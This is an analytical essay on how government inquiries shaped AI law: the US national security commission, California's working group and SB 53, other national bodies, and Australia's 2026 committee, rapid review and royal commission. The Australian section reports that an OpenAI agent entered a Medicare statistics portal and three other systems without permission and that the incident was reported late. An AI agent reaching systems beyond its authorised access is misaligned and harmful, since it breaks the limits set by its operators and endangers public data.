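Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, as part of that year's defence act. NSCAI described its job as recommending ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Congress asked it to examine subjects including competition with other countries, research funding, the workforce, military risks, ethics and data standards. The mandate rested on the assumption that the United States should develop AI faster, so the commissioners had little reason to ask whether anyone should slow it down.

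Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was the vice-chair. Other members included people in senior jobs at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They knew the technology well, but all four companies sold computing services to the government and could expect to gain if it bought more AI.

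#### Two court rulings

The commission at first worked mostly in private. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, it opened none of its meetings to the public in its first year. EPIC requested the commission's records and sued in 2019.

*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* involved two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents that an agency already has. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires some advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their records without waiting for a request. The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the commission, but Judge McFadden (2019) refused to dismiss EPIC's claims under that act.

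In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the same judge ruled that one body could be subject to both laws. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reports that he applied the second law because the commission's members were not federal employees.

By then it was June 2020, nearly two years after Congress had created the commission and nine months before its final report. EPIC (2021) says the rulings forced the commission to hold public meetings. These were useful, and people could watch the commissioners deliberate, but unlike at Thomas Berger's hearings in northern Canada, nobody cross-examined the experts who had briefed the commissioners.

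#### The final report and the defence acts

The commissioners approved their final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, in an online session where they also took questions from the public, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They wanted Congress to double spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached 32 billion dollars in 2026. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists other proposals, including automating many intelligence tasks by 2030 and founding a Digital Service Academy, which would have trained technologists for government work. Schmidt told reporters that the proposals reflected a consensus among the members and the advice of "hundreds and hundreds of experts".

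Some of the commission's advice was already law by then. While they worked, the members had sent Congress batches of proposals with draft legal text that committee staff could put straight into a bill. The annual defence act that became law in January 2021 placed the Pentagon's AI centre under the deputy defence secretary, gave the centre its own power to buy technology, and allowed for a high-level steering committee on emerging technology. The next act, in December 2021, added training in new technologies for senior officials and officers.

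This was a fast and effective way to get advice adopted, and it depended on close relations with legislators. The executive director wrote in the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report* that members of Congress and their staff "worked closely with us". This closeness makes the commission's influence hard to measure, because a congressional committee that wanted a reform could encourage the commissioners to recommend it.

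The successful proposals were also easier to adopt, because they mostly reorganised the Pentagon or trained its staff, and none required a company to stop doing anything. Congress never founded the academy, and spending on civilian AI research stayed far below the commission's target. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt funded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired many of its staff and kept pressing for the commission's ideas. The 9/11 commissioners had similarly used donated money to keep pressing for theirs.

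### California's veto and its working group

California's inquiry followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered the largest AI models. The state legislature had passed it in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to send the attorney general their plans for preventing catastrophes and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, and a new state board would have overseen the models. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

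Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people a "false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

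Newsom announced at the same time that he would work with outside experts. The best known was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Fortune (2024) noted that she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her own AI company had raised $230 million. The other two leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, the computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Supporters of the bill could reasonably suspect that Newsom wanted a report to justify his veto. Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to working with the group, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

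Unlike a typical royal commission, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had no power to demand documents from AI companies and held no public hearings. Its members came from universities and a think tank, and none represented a trade union, company or campaign group.

#### The draft and the comments

The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 outside reviewers of the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause catastrophes, and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of such warnings. Anyone else could comment through an online form. The group received more than 60 responses, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter of them.

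The authors summarised the objections without naming who had made them, and described what they had changed. Some people objected to comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden evidence of harm, because AI companies voluntarily publish a good deal about safety. The authors kept the comparisons but said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. Other people disagreed about whether the law should single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, and the authors strengthened their warning against relying on that measure alone.

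The three-month comment period also left time to add new evidence to the report. The final version noted that in May, Anthropic had added safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them to prevent misuse for weapons. By contrast, Canada's reproductive technology commissioners spent four years on a report that nobody updated.

The group relied on published research, company documents and historical cases, and ran no experiments. Its most direct evidence about AI companies was an index that scored them on how much they disclosed. On average they scored 34% for disclosure about training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had also led the work on the index. A commission with more time might have asked somebody else to check the scores,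 though his involvement doesn't make them wrong.

#### Eight principles

The report does not argue for or against any bill, but offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". The table compares these with SB 53, the law Newsom signed in September 2025, using the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Principle in the California report | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Balance the technology's benefits against its material risks | Nearly the same sentence, in the law's opening findings |
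| Use many kinds of evidence, not only harms already observed | No matching sentence, but developers must assess risks in advance |
| Make early choices carefully, because they are hard to reverse | No matching sentence |
| Give companies reasons to share evidence and follow good practice | Nearly the same sentence |
| Increase transparency | A shorter version of the sentence, and a duty on large developers to publish safety frameworks |
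| Protect whistleblowers, use third-party evaluations and share information publicly | The same sentence without "third-party evaluations" |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful events | A similar sentence, and a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days |
| Match thresholds to the purpose of the rule and keep them up to date | No matching sentence, but a yearly review of whom the law covers |

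Most of the principles are broad enough that both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could accept them. The German Enquete commissions also sometimes reached agreement by wording their advice loosely. But the California report's supporting chapters are more definite, which makes them a better test of its influence.

They also partly answered the Collingridge dilemma. They accepted that nobody could yet forecast the dangers reliably, so they favoured rules that would produce evidence for later legislators, such as disclosure and incident reports. Such rules cost companies relatively little and are easy to correct, but they do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and they help only if somebody reads the reports and acts on them in time.

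### What SB 53 took from the report

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of AI behaviour. Developers must also follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. This makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable, although a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

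SB 53's incident rules closely resemble the group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow list of reportable events, making reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and keeping sensitive details confidential. SB 53 does all three. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency services office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public may also report incidents. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

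The clearest borrowing is in a less prominent part of the law, which requires California's technology department to advise legislators every year on whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to it, how complicated this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These are almost exactly the three considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had listed for choosing a threshold, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

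#### What the legislators left out

On other points, the legislators ignored the group's advice. The group wanted independent researchers to be able to test AI models without companies threatening to ban or sue them. SB 53 gives researchers no such protection. It only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved with each new model. The words missing from the sixth principle correspond to this gap in the law.

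The report had also discussed extending whistleblower protection to contractors. The special protections in SB 53 cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still covers others. In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener said he could not recall the details of amendments made late in the session, and that his office declined to name the people involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these omissions came from bargaining with companies or from a disagreement about the evidence.

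SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had accepted training compute as a first filter but advised against using general measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for much the same reason. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also misses dangerous models from small companies, and its findings state that "additional legislation may be needed" for them. This suggests that the threshold was not his main objection to SB 1047, though he may have minded it less in a law with lighter duties.

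#### Cause or cover

SB 1047 already contained nearly all the main parts of SB 53. It would have required published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster open to researchers. For SB 53, Wiener dropped the parts companies disliked most, including liability for catastrophic harm, a required ability to shut models down, compulsory outside audits and the new state board.

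The timing also limits how much credit the group can take for the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 and amended it in February, before the group's draft appeared. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the late-March version, which had whistleblower protections and the computing cluster but no duty to publish safety plans. The group can't have been the source of the whistleblower protections or the cluster.

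The rest came on 9 July, three weeks after the final report, when Wiener announced amendments on safety plans and incident reports. Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would turn the report's recommendations into law. An analysis for the California Legislature likewise said the bill "seeks to implement" them. But there was an obvious reason to make this claim, since the governor who would decide whether to sign the bill had asked for the report.

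MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, and this explanation fits the evidence best. The group did not invent the compromise, since the biggest laboratories were already publishing safety frameworks and a law requiring them to do so was the obvious next step after SB 1047. But Wiener did not add that requirement until the report had made it much harder for Newsom to refuse. The report served mostly as political cover, though it also influenced the details of incident reporting and the yearly review.

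The report was still useful because it let Newsom and Wiener, who had disagreed in public, support a narrower law without admitting they had been wrong. Li's involvement probably helped too, because she had opposed SB 1047 and had now put her name to a case for regulation. The three leaders praised the law cautiously, saying in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" their principles.

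SB 53 therefore passes the adoption test, at least in part. It is too early to judge whether the law will last. California elects a new governor in November 2026, and the law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Germany, the Senate, Canada and Britain

Four other bodies had less effect on the law, for different reasons.

The Bundestag set up an Enquete commission on AI in June 2018, with 19 deputies and 19 experts. It divided into groups on subjects such as health, work, transport and the media, and met mostly in private. Its report of October 2020 ran to about 800 pages. The members mostly considered AI as a set of tools for particular jobs, such as reading medical scans. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public debate moved to general-purpose systems that could write essays and computer code. The European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 also came before this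 change, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. They could do so because they were still working on the text, whereas the German commission had already dissolved.

In autumn 2023 the United States Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed meetings called "AI Insight Forums". Executives including Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came to the first, along with labour and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, but this settled little because he had not asked what the rules should be. Meeting in private may have let some guests speak more frankly, but it meant the public could not compare what the executives said with what their companies did. The four senators published a "roadmap" in May 2024. It left most of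 the law-making to the Senate's committees and revived the national security commission's target of 32 billion dollars a year for research, but no general AI law followed.

In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed an AI Strategy Task Force of more than two dozen people and gave them 30 days to consult their networks and send him ideas. The public could answer an online questionnaire during the same month. Civil liberties groups and academics objected that 30 days was far too short and that too many of the members came from the AI industry. The government published its strategy in June 2026, more than seven months after the 30 days ended, so it could have given people at least another two or three months to comment without delaying the strategy. A strategy binds nobody outside the government, and Canada's previous attempt at an AI law had died in Parliament in January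 2025.

Britain's most recent inquiry was the most open of the four. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, invited written evidence and questioned witnesses in public. On 14 September 2026 it called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Governments normally have two months to answer such a report, so a reply is due in mid-November. Labour, in power since 2024, has not introduced the law it promised on the most powerful models.

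### Research, hearings and laws

| Body | Research | Public hearings | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security commission | Staff work and expert briefings | No, but public meetings after a court ruling | Parts of two defence acts |
| California working group | A review of existing studies and cases | No, but written comments on a draft | Parts of SB 53 |
| German Enquete commission | Expert members and evidence from specialists | A few public sessions | None directly |
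| US Senate forums | None of their own | No | None |
| Canadian task force | Advice from individual members | No, but an online consultation | None |
| UK human rights committee | Written and oral evidence | Yes | None so far |

The two bodies that changed the law, both American, did some research but held no proper public hearings. Six cases are too few to show that hearings do harm, and the British committee has only just reported. The American bodies probably succeeded because each had a bill that could include its recommendations. The national security commissioners could use the annual defence act, and the California group had a senator who was determined to try again. The German commission and the Canadian task force had nothing similar.

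Both American bodies also succeeded mainly with proposals that the AI industry could accept. Public hearings might have made it harder for California's legislators to drop third-party evaluation quietly. Witnesses could have explained on the record why outsiders needed access, and companies would have had to answer them. Without hearings, the group had to rely on what the laboratories chose to publish about their models.

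## Australia's two AI inquiries of 2026

South Australia announced a royal commission on AI on 10 August 2026, and the federal Parliament created the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. Nobody in the Australian government yet knew that in June an OpenAI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, had got into a government health website without permission.

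OpenAI told the government about the incident in September, a few weeks into the federal committee's work. In November, ministers promised binding rules for frontier AI companies. The committee, the incident and the government's earlier plans could each have led to that promise.

### The Senate committee of 2024

The federal Parliament had investigated AI before. In March 2024 the Senate set up a committee with a Labor chair, Tony Sheldon, and a Greens deputy, David Shoebridge. *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that November, made 13 recommendations. The most important was a new economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, which would also cover general-purpose models.

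The Labor government seemed to be moving the same way, having just consulted on "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI (Australian Government, 2024). But two committee members, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. Both were senators from the Coalition, the alliance of Liberals and Nationals that forms the main opposition. In *Dissenting report*, they called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but they did not want rules that would get in the way of its opportunities. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), Pocock, an independent, complained that ministers had not acted on the committee's interim advice to review how the law should deal with political deepfakes.

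The government took 16 months to reply to the Senate committee, and by then it had changed its mind about a new law. *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan of December 2025, left AI harms to existing regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and give advice. The government's reply of 1 April 2026 grouped the committee's recommendations under seven themes and did not say which ones it accepted (Australian Government, 2026).

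| Senate committee's recommendations | The government's position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–3: a dedicated law on high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Existing laws would remain the foundation |
| 4: more support for Australian AI | Grants, and a new funding round for research partnerships |
| 5–7: protection for workers | Talks with unions and employers, and a review of workplace safety law still in progress |
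| 8–10: openness about copyright material used in training, and payment for it | Still consulting, but no copyright exemption for text and data mining |
| 11–12: rules on automated decisions | A framework in development, and some disclosure duties from December 2026 |
| 13: a coordinated approach to AI infrastructure | Voluntary principles for data centres in preparation |

The only new legal duties in the right-hand column came from a privacy bill that was already before Parliament when the committee reported, so the committee can't take much credit for them. The government's reply also shows another way to avoid rejecting advice, which is to respond by theme. Such a reply lists everything the government is doing related to the subject, and readers have to guess what it has refused. A minister who accepts a recommendation "in principle" at least gives critics an answer they can check later.

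On frontier AI, the government replied by giving the AI Safety Institute 29.8 million Australian dollars over four years and stating that the institute "will not be a regulator".

### What ministers had promised by July

The government's position began to shift in July 2026, before it knew about the incident. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a news summary on an independent MP's website, reports that on 10 July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. He distinguished everyday harms from "frontier risks", which could be entirely new in kind.

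Five days later, in a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI. He aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027, and he set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work.

Most of the detail concerned data centres and copyright. Companies building large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and no company could train AI on Australian books, music or journalism without the artist's control. Albanese did not mention testing frontier models or reporting incidents, and he said the government would not try to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". In the accompanying release, also called *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton listed safety after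 energy and water among the things companies would have to comply with, and promised separate priorities for consumer safety within weeks.

By mid-July the government had committed to a binding law and a date, but had not said that the law would cover the models themselves.

### A committee both sides wanted

The Coalition proposed the Joint Select Committee and the government agreed to support it, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee's members came from both houses of Parliament. Labor MP Jo Briskey was the chair and Liberal senator Jonno Duniam the co-chair.

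The committee had to cover 13 areas, including national security, productivity, living standards, copyright and whether existing laws were adequate. Parliament gave it until 30 November, a little over three months. The public had 25 days from the committee's creation, until 14 September, to send submissions, even less time than Canada's AI task force had allowed. Organisations that had already written to other AI inquiries could reuse that work, but anyone new to the subject had little time to prepare a submission.

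An earlier parliamentary committee had recommended a joint statutory committee on AI and emerging technologies to provide "effective and continuous" oversight (Parliament of Australia, *List of recommendations*), but Parliament created a temporary one instead.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs payments for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it has a portal for Medicare statistics. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and the ABC, says an experimental OpenAI agent got into this portal in June while looking for health statistics, and also got into three other systems. It did not reach patients' records. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary on a news aggregator, says the agent obtained some private files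 of general Medicare data as well as information that was already public.

OpenAI reported the incident later than one might expect. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, also relaying the Guardian, says the company learned of it in August and told the government in mid-September. Head Topics adds that the company sent its report to a low-level public email inbox. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier.

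The committee's October hearings gave members a chance to question OpenAI about the incident in public. But the deadline for written submissions had fallen at about the time the government found out about the incident, so few if any submissions can have discussed it. The federal police also told the committee in a written answer that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

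OpenAI had probably not committed a crime. Computer-crime laws usually punish a person who means to get into a system, and that intent may be impossible to show when a company's agent gets in on its own. Albanese called the direct consequences minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", and both descriptions seem fair. In terms of focusing-event theory, the incident revealed the possibility of greater harm while doing little harm itself.

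### The October letter

On 12 October, with hearings still to come in Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the committee sent Albanese early advice in an open letter of more than six pages. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP, lists the main requests as copyright rules that would keep creators paid and in control of their work, more investment in critical AI infrastructure, and closer oversight of government computer systems to reduce the risk of data breaches. Briskey said not every member agreed with the overall approach but they had reached consensus on the letter.

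Pocock, who also sat on this committee, said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the members sent it. AAP saw a copy on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock complained that the recommendations had been "pre-vetted", that the chair had no time to consider changes, and that the government was using the committee for political purposes. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently, and Briskey praised its members' collaboration across party lines.

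The markings make the letter poor evidence of influence. If an adviser could object to unwelcome proposals in advance, it is no surprise that the government later agreed with the rest. The markings may have an innocent explanation, since a chair who wants results may ask the government what it could accept, as the American national security commissioners did with congressional staff.

Others also had doubts about the committee. On 14 October *The Point*, a site run by the Australia Institute think tank, published an opinion piece headlined "AI Select Committee: an exercise in scrutiny, or a corporate sales pitch?"

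### The November announcement

On 10 November Albanese and three other ministers announced that the Australian AI Standards would include safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
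- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- let independent evaluators assess the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond when the government updates the standards.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The institute still won't be a regulator, which is consistent with the wording of the government's April reply, but the government has given up the idea that existing regulators would be enough. The Australian Computer Society asked where the people qualified to test the models would come from.

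Two of the duties, publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, already apply to large developers in California under SB 53. The duty of independent evaluation goes further than SB 53, because California's legislators left it out. Ministers have not yet said which companies count as frontier AI companies, how large the penalties would be or when the rules would start.

On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department, of the Medicare incident. They included considering a deadline for companies to report misbehaving agents, and protections for those that report incidents or near misses. The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister,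 said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but several only ask officials to consider something, so it can carry those out in full without changing any law. Shoebridge called the package a surrender to the technology industry for this reason. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said fines would not deter such rich companies and that their executives should face criminal liability. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the advice fits the incident, because the full review is unpublished. Information Age reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

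The Coalition supported the announcement, although its senators had dissented from a plan for AI legislation two years earlier. The 2024 plan covered high-risk AI throughout the economy, including in ordinary workplaces. Apart from the effect of the incident, the new rules were probably easier to support because they would apply only to a few very large companies, nearly all of them foreign.

### The final report

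By 24 November the committee had published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman, the report gives more detail on how the promised safeguards could work.

The most ambitious proposal is for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who would work inside an AI laboratory with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. Unlike outside testers, they could see a model before its release and watch how staff responded to warning signs. But Australia has no obvious way to place its own assessors in a laboratory in California. The committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Each country would then not need to send its own evaluators, but Australia would depend on foreign institutes getting access and sharing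 their findings.

The committee also wanted to extend "limited-use" protections, which stop a regulator from using a company's compulsory report of possible unauthorised activity to penalise that company. The regulator could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. A company in OpenAI's position in August would then have less reason to delay reporting, though some people will dislike giving any protection to a company whose agent has broken into a government system.

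Other recommendations covered a licensing system for AI infrastructure such as large data centres, more money for the AI Safety Institute and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Unlike a temporary committee, a standing one could check whether ministers had acted on the other 45 recommendations.

The report leaves open who would issue infrastructure licences and who would need them. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the committee's support for public computing facilities but complained that the report did not say how to pay for them. The academy proposed a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators.

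The members disagreed most visibly about copyright. The majority wanted an easier and fairer way for creators to be paid when companies train language models on their work in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that break the rules. Companies would have to negotiate a deal where the owner of the work was easy to identify. But the majority did not expressly recommend requiring companies to get permission first.

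Pocock wrote a dissenting report of at least 294 numbered paragraphs. He argued that AI companies should have to ask creators for permission to use their work, rather than creators having to opt out. He also wanted the government to leave copyright law unchanged for three years while it enforced existing protections. The two sides agree that creators should be paid, but Pocock's approach would also let creators refuse to have their work used.

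### What the incident and the committee changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The Senate committee recommends a dedicated AI law |
| December 2025 | The National AI Plan relies on existing laws |
| 1 April 2026 | The government replies to the Senate committee |
| June | OpenAI's agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 10 July | Charlton indicates that ministers are considering new regulatory powers |
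| 15 July | Albanese promises mandatory standards, with a bill in early 2027 |
| August | OpenAI learns what its agent did |
| 20 August | Parliament creates the Joint Select Committee |
| Mid-September | OpenAI tells the government |
| 12 October | The committee sends its letter |
| 10 November | The government announces duties for frontier AI companies and accepts the rapid review's advice |
| By 24 November | The committee publishes its final report |

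The Medicare incident cannot have led to the committee or the July promise of a mandatory law, because the government didn't know about it yet. Earlier hacking incidents abroad might have contributed to them. The final report cannot have led to the November announcement, because it came after the announcement.

White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the November measures as the government's response to the incident. This is only partly right, because ministers had already promised binding standards and a date for the bill, and were considering new powers for regulators. But between July and November the published plan, which had covered data centres and copyright, expanded to include model safety, and the incident is the most likely reason. It led directly to the rapid review, which recommended considering compulsory incident reports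 and changes to the criminal law, and ministers announced the two sets of measures together. Charlton's remarks suggest that some rules on frontier AI might have followed without the incident, though probably later and with less on incidents.

The committee's effect is harder to identify. The government said its measures aligned with the October letter, but the letter had bipartisan support, so the government would benefit from saying this even if it had already decided on the measures. The prime minister's office had also seen a draft of the letter. AAP's summary does not mention evaluating frontier models, though the letter was probably too long for a news report to cover in full.

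The committee may have affected political support for the rules more than their content. Its members gave the Coalition a share in the result before ministers announced anything, which had not happened in 2024. The Coalition might have supported tougher rules after the incident anyway, but it had asked for an inquiry before anyone in Parliament knew about the incident. If its support lasts, the rules are more likely to survive a change of government.

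The committee's clearest additions are embedded evaluators, the extended limited-use protections, infrastructure licences and a standing committee. The government's November announcement included none of them, though the rapid review had recommended exploring some protection for companies that report. If these additions appear in the bill in 2027, the evidence that the committee changed the law will be much stronger.

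### South Australia's royal commission

South Australia's royal commission began work on 1 October 2026 and must report by 1 July 2027. It has three commissioners and a budget of up to 3 million Australian dollars. More than thirty years ago, Canada's commission on reproductive technologies cost about eight times as much, so the South Australian commission will have to rely mostly on existing research and witness testimony. It does have nine months, about three times as long as the federal committee had.

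Their terms of reference exclude national security, cyber security, copyright and data centres. Some of these exclusions make sense for a state inquiry, because copyright and defence are federal responsibilities. Excluding data centres is a less obvious choice, since states have a large say in where companies can build them, but Albanese was already asking the state premiers to agree to national rules.

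The exclusions cover much of what people usually mean by frontier risk. The terms would exclude the Medicare incident as a cyber security matter and, presumably, a model that helped someone build a biological weapon as a national security matter. The commissioners could still study what happens when an agent makes a dangerous mistake in a state hospital, when a chatbot harms a vulnerable user or when employers replace workers with AI. They could also consider who should be liable for an agent that ignores its instructions. But they would find it difficult to examine how developers might lose control of an agent without discussing how the agent could break into other computers.

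The inquiry also faces questions about its independence, because the state government has an agreement with OpenAI and the commissioners have links to industry. Neither fact shows that the report will be biased. Brian Flowers had worked in the nuclear industry, and this made his commission's warnings about nuclear waste more convincing. A current financial interest is different, and a commissioner who has one should at least declare it and stay out of decisions that affect the company. The agreement with OpenAI is a problem for the government as well as the commissioners, because critics will ask whether ministers wanted the answer if the inquiry recommends that the state use more AI. Publishing the agreement and calling OpenAI to give evidence in public would help. South Australia has particular reason to take this seriously, because distrust of the government helped defeat the plan that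 came out of its nuclear commission.

The timing limits what the commissioners can achieve nationally. If the federal government keeps to its plan, its bill will reach Parliament several months before they report, and a federal law would override any conflicting state law. Their advice is therefore likely to matter most for services the state runs itself, such as hospitals, schools and the police.

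## Whether an inquiry can be fast and well informed enough for frontier AI

South Australia's royal commissioners have nine months to write their report, and AI companies will probably release several new models in that time. More of their advice will be out of date when they deliver it if AI improves quickly or if their recommendations rely heavily on what today's models can do.

### How far AI could advance during an inquiry

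The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

In 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, horizons would grow by a factor of 2<sup>9/4</sup>, or about 4.8, during a nine-month inquiry.

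American proposals range more widely. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) asks for an initial report in six months. A bill by Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would allow 13 months for a final report, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025.

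| Inquiry | Length in months | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's federal AI committee | About 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Baird's commission, initial report | 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| South Australia's royal commission | 9 | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Warner–Rounds commission, final report | 13 | 9.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
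| A typical British inquiry | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |

The 512-fold figure is not a reliable forecast, since the four-month rate rests on only a few years of data. But the table shows that the doubling time matters as much as the deadline, because thirteen months at the slower rate bring less change than nine months at the faster one.

Legislators also need time to act after a report. If Congress took five to eight months, as it did after the Kemeny, Aspin–Brown and 9/11 reports, the Warner–Rounds timetable would extend to 18–21 months. At the faster rate, growth over that period would be 23-fold to 38-fold.

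METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached about that level. If a model had a true horizon of 16 hours when an inquiry began, its successors would reach about 76 hours (nearly two working weeks) after nine months and 152 hours after 13 months. METR would need longer tasks to confirm either figure, so commissioners would need other evidence as well to know how far AI had advanced while they were sitting.

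Growth in capability makes advice obsolete only when models pass a point at which the right decision changes. If a dangerous hacking task takes an expert a week, a model whose horizon rises from two days to two weeks has passed that point, but one whose horizon rises from one minute to five has not. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, so a long horizon on them doesn't mean that a model can run a laboratory.

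Some parts of an inquiry's report go out of date much sooner than others. A statement that no model can do a certain task may be wrong by the time the report is printed, but a recommendation that companies report serious incidents within 15 days makes as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. The same is true of a limit that an inspector can check without following the latest science, such as the Warnock Committee's 14-day rule for embryo research.

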